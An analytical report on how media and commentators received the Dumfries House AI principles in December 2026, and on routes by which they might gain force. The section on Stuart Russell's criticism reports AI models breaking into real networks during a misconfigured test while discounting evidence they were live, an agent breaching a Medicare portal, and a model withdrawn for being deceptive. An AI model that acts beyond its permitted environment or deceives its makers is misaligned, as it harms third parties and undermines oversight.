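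In The National, an Emirati newspaper, McElroy used the word "misuse", which isn't in Ditchley's announcement. The word fits the King's September warning about AI in the wrong hands and the red line on biological weapons. It fits the rest of the text less well, because a hospital program that refuses someone treatment may be working as its owners intended. The summary under the headline describes a search for an AI "product" that best serves human dignity, but nobody at Dumfries House was looking for a product.

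Marie Claire's headline is the least reliable. It begins *King Charles Warns of Devastating Future "Consequences"* and continues that he revealed "He Has 'Little Time to Lose'" (Mackelden, 2026). The King said "we have little time to lose" in making AI safe, meaning everyone. Because the article opens with his 2024 cancer diagnosis, a hurried reader could easily think he was talking about his health. In the Reuters report, the word "consequences" comes from his remark that decisions and their consequences "will remain ours", where he doesn't describe them as devastating.

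The title of the same web page also quotes the King as saying that the window of time "is only getting shorter". The Associated Press attributes almost the same words to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was talking about the time left to get the science right. Unless the King happened to use the same phrase, Marie Claire misattributed the quote.

*King Charles Releases his "Dumfries House Principles" for Artificial Intelligence* (Worrall, 2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That, was the only one of the fifteen articles to appear on Sunday 6 December. Its summary covers only two principles, serving people and the environment and sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and leaves out caution, accountability and safety. The choice makes sense for a blog about climate policy, but it makes the document look like an environmental manifesto.

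### Rules, pledges and authors

Fourteen of the fifteen headlines mention the King, and none mentions the Ditchley Foundation, which facilitated the talks and published the text. This is understandable, since the King is far better known than Ditchley, and Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, credits the King's "unique convening power" with making the gathering possible. But several outlets also presented the King as the author of the principles. In its headline, iefimerida.gr wrote that Charles wants to put rules on AI, followed by "the 10 principles he sets" (translated). Worrall calls them "his" principles.

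According to Ditchley, the King was only the host. A British monarch who wrote rules for an industry would be doing the job of ministers and Parliament.

Other outlets credited the principles to different groups. Politico's headline, as Thesis9 lists it, was "Big Tech sets new AI 'principles' with King Charles III", which puts the companies first. LaCasse, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, used "UK secures latest AI safety pledges", which suggests the British government got promises from the companies. The government had people in the talks and the prime minister attended the party, but Ditchley is a charity and the companies made no pledges.

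The word "rules" appears in three of the fifteen headlines, and also in the BBC's, which Thesis9 gives as "Tech giants agree to 10 rules for AI development after meeting with the King". Breaking a rule usually has consequences. Thesis9 used the word only to ask whether the King's rules were legally binding, and its article begins with "No". Faisal corrected the headline's "rules agreed" in the body of the article.

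The word "agree" is the more serious problem, because no company is known to have signed anything. But LaCasse describes "the signing of the new principles". Thesis9 explains that the principles are voluntary, then ends by asking whether anyone will hold "the signatories" to them.

The best correction is Viply's *König Charles warnt vor KI-Gefahren* (2026), published on a German celebrity news site on Friday afternoon. It relays the Guardian's report that the companies had not expressly committed themselves to the guidelines. Palace sources said the companies were showing their support by contributing to the text and attending the reception. Viply's article is a much better guide to what the companies did than the IAPP's.

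Even Viply was not consistent. It describes the text as ten voluntary guidelines, but its introduction uses "Regelwerk", which means a set of rules.

Some reporters also changed the strength of individual principles. The seventh is that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Reuters kept "should", but the Associated Press wrote that AI "must" have these qualities. LaCasse wrote that developers "will build" models that have them. This wording turned an opinion about AI in general into a promise by particular companies, although the original sentence doesn't mention developers.

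Even a careful translation can lose distinctions in the original. Κομνηνού lists all ten principles in Greek and uses the verb "πρέπει", which covers both "must" and "should", in seven of them. The English headings use "must" only for serving people and the environment and for human accountability, so readers of the Greek cannot tell that these two principles are firmer than the others. Κομνηνού also introduces the principles as a framework that will ensure human control of the technology forever, which no list of principles could do.

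### Who read past the headings

Coverage of the practical implications was patchy:

| Account | What it reported from the practical implications |
|---|---|
| ABC News (Associated Press) | Developers must address "potential existential risks" |
| The Straits Times (Reuters) | Nothing specific |
| Constantin | Nothing specific |
| LaCasse | Nothing specific |
| Viply, relaying the Guardian | International red lines on biological weapons and self-replicating systems |
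| Thesis9, relaying Politico | Appeals to a person, protection of children and vulnerable adults, opposition to data centres |
| Faisal | Human decisions on killing, conviction and care; unchecked power; energy, water and land; entry-level jobs |

The two fullest accounts appeared on little-known websites on the Saturday. Agency reporters have to write quickly, and the Associated Press had published its first version by 12.44 pm London time on the Friday. But the document is only five pages long, and Ditchley's announcement linked to it.

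Coverage that left out the implications made the principles look emptier than they are. Someone who relied on Reuters would have learned that prudence is common sense and that benefits should be shared fairly, and could reasonably have concluded that the principles were platitudes. They would not have learned that the text calls for a person to make any decision to convict someone, and for patients to be able to appeal to a human. These passages are not binding, but they are specific enough to dispute.

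The headlines also left out the King's modesty about the text. Mackelden, citing Hello! magazine, quotes him as saying the principles "are not, and could never be, the final word" on such a fast-moving subject. According to Κομνηνού, he hoped they would widen the international discussion and help it move from declarations to action.

### "Machina Carta"

Thesis9 reports that the label "Machina Carta" was all over Saturday's front pages, and credits it to The Times. The label is a pun on Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, and does not appear in Ditchley's announcement.

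The King has himself used names like "Machina Carta". In 2021 he launched the Terra Carta, on sustainable business, and Fortune (2026) quotes him recalling the Astra Carta of 2023, on the sustainable exploration of space. Whoever coined the new name may have had these in mind, and anyone who knew about them could easily suppose that the King had chosen it.

By Saturday afternoon, Κομνηνού had reported the joke as a plan, writing that the ten principles were meant to form the basis of a future AI charter provisionally named "Machina Carta". Ditchley has announced no such charter. The web address of Mackelden's article, published that evening, gives the name as "machina carter".

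The label doesn't hold up well as a comparison. Magna Carta was a settlement between King John and rebel barons who had taken London. In *A speech by HRH The Prince of Wales*, Charles, then Prince of Wales, described it as an "extraordinary agreement" to which John had assented. The charter mainly bound the king, and much of it was specific. John promised not to imprison any free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or the law of the land, and not to levy certain taxes without the kingdom's common counsel. He also promised to remove the fish weirs from the Thames, which people could check for themselves.

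The charter also included a means of enforcement. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to watch over it. If the king broke a promise and did not put things right within forty days, they could seize his castles and lands until he did, but they could not harm him or his family.

The Dumfries House Principles have no equivalent of the twenty-five barons. The roles are also nearly reversed, since a king with very little power invited powerful companies to discuss limits on themselves, whereas in 1215 armed subjects forced limits on a powerful king. An executive who left Dumfries House early would have risked some bad publicity, far less than John, who would have risked losing his kingdom if he had walked out of the talks at Runnymede.

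Thesis9 defends the label on the grounds that supporters hope people will one day use the principles to hold a powerful technology to account. History offers some support for this, because Magna Carta failed at first. The Pope annulled it after about ten weeks, and England went back to civil war. It owes its reputation to later kings, who reissued it without the clause on the twenty-five barons, and to Parliament and the courts, which treated it as law. A few of its clauses are still in force. But Magna Carta began as a grant of legal rights, so the Dumfries House Principles would have much further to go.

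### Comment and opinion

None of the fifteen articles is a newspaper editorial or a signed opinion column. This is only weak evidence that newspapers published none, because comment often follows the news by a day or two and fourteen of the fifteen articles had appeared by Saturday. Thesis9 comes closest to a verdict in its explainer, where it calls the principles "a statement of intent" and expects them to make little difference that users will notice in the short term.

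## December 2026: what company leaders, researchers and critics said

Reporters quoted only a handful of people on the principles in the first three days, and nearly all approved. Their approval counts for less because two of the statements came from the publisher's announcement and two of the speakers work for companies that helped with the text. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, also approved but made a serious criticism.

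### The people who welcomed the principles

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most extensive comments. On 4 December, The Straits Times quoted him as valuing the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, people's relationship with technology and how countries can work together. He spoke of looking beyond regulation although Britain has no general AI law. His company also has an obvious interest in discussing other subjects, because it would have to obey any new regulation.

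Still, ABC News quotes Hassabis as saying that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right". Google DeepMind can't create that time alone, because its rivals would keep going if it slowed down. It would take an agreement among the companies or regulation that applied to all of them.

Thesis9 reports that Hassabis also wanted AI to be a tool for science and human progress, not an unaccountable, fully autonomous or conscious entity. This goes further than the principles, which leave open what AI should ultimately become. The standard would be awkward for the industry, which sells AI agents largely on their ability to work with little supervision, though the word "fully" would still allow some autonomy.

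George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, spoke for OpenAI in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement of 4 December. He now deals with governments on the company's behalf, and they are potential customers as well as potential regulators. He said that developers have a responsibility to ensure "that people are always in control", which is a much bigger duty than the one in the fifth principle.

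At least one of OpenAI's decisions fits Osborne's words. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that it didn't behave as its makers intended. But people were not always in control of OpenAI's agents in 2026, as the Australian government learned in September.

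John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the most practical response of the four. In the same announcement, he said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into "responsible practice". For Lazar this means making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. An auditor could check for all three, and they still apply in the years after a product's launch.

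Lazar's academy advises on AI and had that week published a guide to adopting it sustainably, so the academy benefits when people take the subject seriously. He may also expect too much of engineers. An engineer who finds a fault can report it, but a manager usually decides whether to postpone the launch.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles a "timely" step. ABC News quotes nothing else from him, so it is unclear whether he approves of everything in the document. He has campaigned for years for people to control their own data, which none of the ten headlines mentions.

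Andrew Rogoyski, who is in charge of innovation and partnerships at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, spoke to the Associated Press before Ditchley released the text. He commented on why technology leaders accept the King's invitations, not on the principles, so he shouldn't count as a supporter or an opponent.

### Stuart Russell's criticism

According to Thesis9's 5 December summary of his response to the BBC, Russell welcomed the principles but said that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He cited recent cyber-attacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects data online. More broadly, he criticised governments for courting AI firms with incentives while the firms themselves warn that their products are dangerous.

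This is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, so its exact wording deserves little weight. It also doesn't specify which attacks Russell meant. Neither he nor the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he heads, appears to have published a statement about the principles in the first days.

Russell has no AI product to sell, but he isn't neutral. He has argued for years that developers should build AI differently. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (8 November 2026), he proposed systems that remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's. Stricter rules would probably bring more attention and money to such research.

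#### The break-ins of 2026

Two cases from 2026 fit his point about cyber-attacks well, whether or not he had them in mind.

In the first, Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computer networks. The models were supposed to attack only simulated networks and were told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In four incidents, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers download ready-made code.

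Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

In the second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

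In both cases, the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models broke into had no say in the risk. Anthropic chose which dangerous skills to test, how to separate the test from the internet and, once that separation had failed, when to tell the public. If a chemical company ran an experiment that could contaminate its neighbours' water, few people would be happy to let it set the safety precautions by itself.

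The companies can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that accidents also happen in heavily regulated industries, and that a law would not necessarily have caught a configuration mistake. Anthropic also published an unflattering account of its own models, which a company that feared punishment might have hesitated to do. But Russell's point, as reported, is about who decides. A duty to notify the affected government within days could have let Australian officials check their systems in June or July instead of September, though it would not have prevented the Medicare breach.

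#### Encryption

The case for outside decisions is even stronger on encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, medical records and private messages secret. Zvi (2026), in the 3 December newsletter *AI #197*, noted two joint statements from that week. In one, three American bodies that deal with cybersecurity, including the National Security Agency, discussed recent advances in breaking codes and computer systems. In the other, eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. Faisal adds that the National Security Agency had urged AI laboratories to pause some of their cryptography research.

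If a laboratory's model discovered a quick way to break a common form of encryption, a few executives would decide what to do with it, and any choice would affect almost everyone who uses the internet. Publishing the method would let criminals use it before banks had replaced their software. Keeping it secret would leave everyone exposed to whoever found it next, and telling only one government would give its spies an enormous advantage. The agency's request doesn't really take the decision away from the executives, because a laboratory can refuse.

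The heads of two of the companies seem to partly agree with Russell. Euronews' *Should governments, not AI firms, decide how to handle AI risks?* (2026) reported on 7 December that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the US government should decide how AI firms deal with flaws in cryptography. Dario Amodei of Anthropic backs a global pause in AI development, but only if China takes part. Altman's approach would take the decision away from the companies, but a bank in Nairobi or Manchester would still depend on officials its customers never elected.

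#### What Russell would do instead

Russell's recent proposals would require much more than a set of principles. In the November interview he worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He expected that within a year they would be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, because users could strip out the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons. Since nobody can recall software once it has spread, he suggested that manufacturers build chips with a security lock that users could not remove.

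This is a limit of any text that depends on its participants' goodwill. Even if all six companies that Ditchley named followed the principles perfectly, a developer that took no part could release a dangerous model for anyone to download. A hardware lock would apply to that developer too, provided its model needed the locked chips. But chipmakers would be unlikely to add a lock voluntarily if customers could buy unlocked chips elsewhere, so governments would probably have to require it.

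In 2025 Russell also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. BreakingNews.ie's *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI superintelligence* quotes him as writing that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The conditions for lifting the prohibition would put the burden of proof on developers. The Dumfries House Principles contain no comparable provision, but Russell still welcomed them.

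### Who was missing from the first reports

The accounts by Reuters, Thesis9 and Faisal quote no opponents of AI regulation and nobody from a trade union, an artists' group or a campaign to abolish the monarchy. They also quote nobody from the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British body that researches AI's effects on society), the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, or the Future of Life Institute. Any of these may have responded on their own websites or in other newspapers, and some were probably still reading the text, which came out on a Friday.

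None of the ten headlines mentions copyright or creative work, which gives artists a particular reason to feel left out. Many object that American companies train AI on their work without giving credit, and the King had seemed to support them. When he honoured the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in 2025, he said it was "important to keep battling", according to Geo News' *King Charles speaks out on the threats of AI* (2025).

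### Does a voluntary text take the place of a law?

One objection is that a minister who doesn't want a fight with the industry can point to the principles and say that the companies are already behaving responsibly. Thesis9 notes that critics have raised this objection to a long series of earlier pledges, and Russell came close to raising it about the new one. Given the companies' mixed record on their earlier promises, relying on that assurance would serve the public poorly.

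In Britain, at least, the principles can't explain the lack of an AI law. Jones found no standalone AI bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. That was four months before the Dumfries House meeting and almost seven before Ditchley published anything. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global agreement on AI in the same week that he attended the palace reception, which suggests he didn't think the principles were enough.

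A government would also get very little in return for giving up a law. Stan reported in September that the Dumfries House meeting had produced no commitments, and the December text added no promise by any particular company. The danger is more likely to come later, once people have forgotten how little the companies promised. If a minister cites the principles as a reason not to introduce a bill, that will support the critics' argument.

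### Did the companies write their own standard?

Thesis9 observed that companies had helped to draft the text, but did not object to it on that ground. That objection is an older one, a version of the charge of ethics washing. Krasodomski's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, made a related point in September about Anthropic's call to slow down. He thought people should take the warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. A standard that only rich companies can afford to meet would protect them from smaller competitors, even if they sincerely believed in it.

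The Dumfries House text doesn't look much like a standard of that sort. A start-up could follow most of it as easily as Microsoft could, and the passage against unchecked power would, if anything, count against the largest firms. The requirement that a person make any decision to convict someone or refuse them care also rules out products that an AI company might like to sell.

However, the customers would bear most of the cost of that rule. Hospitals would have to employ enough doctors to make the decisions, and courts would need enough judges. Likewise, employers who use AI would bear most of the cost of protecting entry-level jobs. The passage on data centres is different, because the technology companies themselves might have to spend more or build elsewhere. To some extent, the published accounts do show many duties falling on others, as one would expect if the companies had influenced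 the text in their own favour. But one would expect the same if the drafters had simply started with the people AI might harm and asked who was closest to them.

### Did confidential drafting shut people out?

In 2023 unions and campaigners complained that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. The same complaint could be made about the eleven weeks of private talks, though nobody quoted in the first reports raised it.

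Private talks can produce a worse text as well as an unfair process. A nurse could have told the drafters how quickly an approval screen becomes a formality on a busy night shift, and someone living beside a data centre could have told them whether the developer's public meeting had changed anything. The principles cover both subjects, and civil society took part, so the drafters may have heard from such people, but nobody outside the talks can know without a list of names.

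In Ditchley's favour, a text with no legal force can't take away anyone's rights, so the people left out have lost less than they would if Parliament had passed a law in secret. They can also still influence what happens next. The King said the principles could never be the final word, and Ditchley could still invite public comments and publish a revised version. The objection will be much harder to answer if the text stays unchanged and people begin to treat it as society's settled view.

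### Is the wording too broad to breach?

Thesis9 wrote that most of the principles' headlines, on their own, are "broad statements that few would disagree with", but found the practical implications more interesting.

Anthropic's accidental break-ins can reasonably be read as either breaking or following the second headline, on prudence at the frontier, so the headline doesn't settle much. A critic would say that a prudent company checks whether its test network is connected to the internet before it tells a model to attack. Anthropic could reply that prudence requires testing a model for dangerous skills before release, and that it investigated when the test went wrong.

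By contrast, almost anyone who had read the practical implications would call it a breach if a prison let software refuse parole and gave the prisoner no human to appeal to. The objection is therefore about right for the headlines on progress and prudence, but mostly wrong for the passages on grave decisions. Lazar's approach could help with the vaguer parts. If a company had to name the person responsible for separating its tests from the internet, outsiders would at least know whom to ask.

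### Should a monarch take part?

No named critic in the first reports objected to the King's role, but the argument against it is familiar from his years of campaigning on the environment. Voters cannot remove a king, and politicians who disagree with him find it awkward to say so in public. A cause that looks harmless can also become party-political. In September 2026, the heads of the largest companies and the American president already disagreed over whether to slow AI down.

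The usual defence is that a monarch may encourage and warn, and the King recommended no law. He also acted with the government's knowledge, since a minister came to the first meeting and the prime minister to the reception. His son Prince Harry, who gave up royal duties in 2020, signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The King could not have signed it without appearing to tell Parliament what to do.

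When the King said in his December speech that he hoped for faster implementation of the principles, he came closer to taking a political position than that defence allows. Most of the principles are for companies to implement, but governments need to negotiate the international red lines on biological weapons and self-replicating systems. Asking for those quickly means asking for a foreign policy, even if few people would oppose it.

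The Next Web pointed out before the September meeting that Britain's formal AI channels were faltering. The King's supporters could take this as a reason for him to step in. It also gives his critics a better argument than the constitutional one. If company leaders will accept an invitation from the King but not from a minister, the government has a problem, and a palace reception would hide that problem without solving it.

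### Does a public standard make failures easier to show?

The main argument for the principles, which Thesis9 made about this text directly, is that a written standard gives critics of the industry "something concrete to point at". If a company stopped letting people appeal to a human, for example, or designed a product to manipulate children, critics could compare its conduct with the text. Parliamentarians did much the same in 2025 with the promises Google had made in Seoul.

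Google had put its name to those promises, but no company is known to have signed the Dumfries House text, so any of them could disown an inconvenient passage. Yet five of the six companies that Ditchley names (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon) were among the eight that signed the joint statement on encryption that same week.

Critics can get around this fairly easily by asking each company whether it accepts a particular passage, such as the right to appeal to a person. A company that said yes would be making a public commitment, and a no would be embarrassing so soon after the reception at Buckingham Palace. A refusal to answer would also be worth reporting. Faisal called the principles a rare piece of common ground in a competitive industry, and the companies' answers would quickly show how much they actually agree.

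A standard can help hold a company to account only if someone finds out what the company did. Anyone can see whether a hospital has an appeals desk, but an AI agent's actions can be harder to detect. The Australian government did not know for about three months that an AI agent had been inside its health portal.

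## How the principles could take effect after December 2026

A non-binding text can gain force when a government borrows from it, as legislators did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The British government was already seeking an international agreement on AI when Ditchley published the Dumfries House Principles. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, five days after the King's meeting in Scotland.

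### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham set out the details on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that he used "dangerous tipping point" to mean the moment when AI starts to improve itself with nobody guiding it, and people can neither fully follow the changes nor be sure of controlling them. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in Manchester that November.

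The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact. They overlap with the Dumfries House text only in part:

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest part of the Dumfries House text | What the accounts of that text lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Human accountability for the gravest decisions | A way to detect faults and stop a system |
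| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | AI should be "transparent by design" | Any duty to report incidents |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Power "should not be unaccountable" | Anyone to do the checking |
| AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | AI must serve people; a red line on biological weapons | Little |

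The biggest gaps concern incident reports and independent checks, which would also cost developers the most. Telling a government within days that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers is expensive and embarrassing, whereas any company can agree that AI should be a force for good. Burnham's list, however, has nothing as specific as the rule that a person must make any decision to kill or convict. A negotiator who wants concrete wording could borrow that rule.

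Burnham does not appear to have linked the two projects in public. His statement of 30 November doesn't mention the King's initiative, but this is weak evidence because Ditchley published the principles four days later. He then attended the palace reception, but neither The Straits Times nor ABC News quotes him connecting the principles with the G20, and Thesis9 treats the two as separate.

He may prefer to keep them apart. In his statement he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) had already reported his view that the biggest decisions should not be left to technology companies. A text that those companies helped to write in private would be an awkward starting point. Using it would also involve the King if the negotiations turned into a quarrel with Washington.

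The best argument for using the principles anyway is that they already exist, because Burnham thinks waiting until the summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to a Thesis9 report citing Politico. Leaders or ministers could welcome the principles in a sentence at an earlier meeting, as the G20 did in 2019 with principles drawn from the OECD's. But the government's own interim plan is more concrete. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. The seventh principle lets developers decide which tests to run before calling a model safe, but a standard can specify those tests.

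The main obstacle is President Trump. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so the United States alone could block the compact.

Still, Trump had said earlier that month, according to Reuters, that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A non-binding compact might meet that condition. Six American companies have already promised Trump that they will partner with outside evaluators, so the idea of independent checks is not new to the White House. The compact will probably have soft wording. If so, the headlines, which are the least useful part of the Dumfries House text, would be the source of anything it took from the principles.

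### Laws in Britain and the United States

Britain still had no general AI law in early December 2026, and Burnham did not announce a bill for one on 30 November. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. If ministers later decide to legislate, they will probably make that decision in the committee. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expected the following year to be hugely important for AI regulation, but mainly because of Britain's ambitions abroad.

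The nearest thing to AI legislation in Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Cyber security had become urgent because of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The bill did not cover government services such as that department. Ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to reviewing whether the bill should cover those services.

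The bill is partly related to the Dumfries House red line on attacks against critical systems, but its duties fall on the organisations that might be attacked. A developer whose agent did the damage would not have to report anything unless it also ran a service that the bill covers. A 24-hour deadline also does not help an organisation that has not noticed the intruder. The principles on grave decisions, children and entry-level jobs would need other laws, and the government has not proposed any that refer to these principles.

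American law matters more, because the six companies are American or have American owners. Swenson (2026) wrote in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI but might do so because the Democrats had won control in November's elections and were stressing the need for regulation. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Members of Congress also have no obvious reason to start from a text that a British charity published when they could use California's law or the September accord.

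### How a principle can reach a British court

A principle can also acquire some legal weight without a new law if a government adopts it as guidance for its own staff. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion of March 2026, explains how this might work. The Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns on digital rights, commissioned the opinion to show how people could challenge the government's use of AI.

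The lawyers found eleven principles that recur in the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations on AI and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Britain has not written these texts into domestic law, but the lawyers found nine of the eleven principles in the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, a guide for public bodies that the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. They appear there as fairly practical instructions, such as having "meaningful human control at the right stage".

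The next step is to hold a department to the Playbook. English courts generally expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The lawyers also argue that the Playbook should influence how judges apply existing laws on equality, human rights and data protection. In a broadly similar case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, although no law dealt specifically with that technology.

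The opinion applies the argument to two Home Office tools for asylum cases. One summarises what applicants said in their interviews, and the other searches official information about the countries they fled. Both write new text for the caseworker to read. In a pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, and the Home Office had not explained how it measured accuracy. Applicants don't see the output, and the lawyers understood that applicants aren't told about the use of AI. The lawyers concluded that the Home Office was not following the Playbook in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it wasn't.

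Lawyers for a campaign group made this argument, and a judge might give the Playbook much less weight than they do. But if a court accepted it, a few lines that governments agreed in Paris in 2019 could help an asylum seeker in London.

No public body is known to have adopted the Dumfries House Principles yet. The government could adopt them by revising the Playbook, and they would add to its coverage of democracy and sustainability, the two subjects the lawyers found missing. The Dumfries House passage against unchecked power is relevant to democracy, and the third and eighth principles cover the environment.

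The asylum tools also show where the strictest Dumfries House rule falls short. A human caseworker still decides each claim, so the Home Office could say it complies. But if the summary leaves out an arrest that makes the applicant's fear of persecution credible, the caseworker decides the claim without that evidence. A right to appeal to a person would help only if the applicant could see the summary and point out what was missing.

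### Lawsuits that quote the companies

In the United States, people are already using companies' public statements against them in court. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad California law against unlawful and unfair business practices.

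Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are attempts to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or surpasses people. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

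Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, which would make it hard for them to argue in court that nobody foresaw the danger. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a securities filing from that same week, in which Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

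The suit will probably fail, since the nonprofits are asking a single state judge to halt much of an industry under a general statute. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. But a lawsuit can change what a company does before a judgment. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked a judge to bar new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until more safeguards were in place. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but no company has done anything comparable because of the Dumfries House text.

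Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which contributed to the principles, are also defendants in California. A lawyer could cite the principles' passage on "potential existential risks" as further evidence that the industry considers these risks real and thinks developers must address them. The passage would be weaker evidence than the executives' own words, because no company is known to have signed the text. George Osborne's statement that developers must ensure "that people are always in control" would be more useful, because he made it on OpenAI's behalf.

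Regulators could also use a company's public statements to accuse it of deceiving its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken promises, for example about privacy, as a deceptive practice. If a company advertised that anyone its software turned down could appeal to a person, and there was no such person, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. This approach works badly for general promises such as "safe, honest, and transparent by design", which sounds more like ordinary advertising. So the practical implications could matter to a regulator, but only once a company had adopted them in its own name.

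But lawsuits like these give companies a reason to say less. Executives who know that their warnings may be quoted against them in court could stop giving them, and company lawyers could insist on vaguer principles.

Agreeing on anything specific with a competitor also carries legal risk. In September another group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The companies also face a separate lawsuit for pressing ahead. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) covered the antitrust case on 23 September, less than a week after the Dumfries House meeting, so the companies' lawyers probably had it in mind during the confidential talks. That may be one reason the principles have no signatories and no headline about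 racing. An agreement led by governments, such as the Manchester Compact, would be safer for the companies to join.

### What the companies could change themselves

None of the six companies appears to have announced in the first days that it would change a policy, contract or safety framework because of the principles. A few days is a short time for a large company to revise such documents, so this silence is only weak evidence that the companies won't change them. If it lasted until the summer of 2027, it would be stronger evidence.

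Contracts are the most promising place to start, because they can bind organisations that took no part in the talks. For example, a company that sells software for ranking intensive care patients could require in its licence that a named doctor decide every refusal and see the patient's notes as well as the rank. A hospital that ignored this would breach the contract, even if its staff had never heard of Ditchley.

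The supplier would risk losing the sale to a rival with a less restrictive licence, but the buyer can remove that risk by requiring the same term of every bidder. Britain's National Health Service, the prison service or a local council could do this without an Act of Parliament. This may be the easiest way to give the principles some force, but no public body has said it will try it.

A developer's safety framework would be the natural place for the red line on AI that copies itself. The developer could name its tests for this ability and state what it will do if a model passes them.

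### Who will follow up

The Ditchley Foundation has promised only to keep supporting international efforts on AI. In its announcement, it does not set a date for a review, ask the companies to report on what they have done, or name anyone to collect such reports. The King's Foundation announces no further work in D'Cruz's statement.

Ditchley is also poorly placed to check whether companies follow the principles. Executives come to its discussions because they can speak in confidence, and they might stop coming if Ditchley published their failings. A university or a group of journalists could do the checking without that conflict, although they would see only what the companies chose to show them.

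A modest version would need no new institution. Ditchley could ask each of the six companies which passages it accepts, what it has changed and who at the company is responsible, then publish the replies without grading them. Critics could also ask which passages the companies accept, but Ditchley is more likely to get answers. If the companies replied after six months, the interval Wang and colleagues suggested for the White House commitments, the answers would arrive in early June 2027, about two weeks before the Geneva summit.
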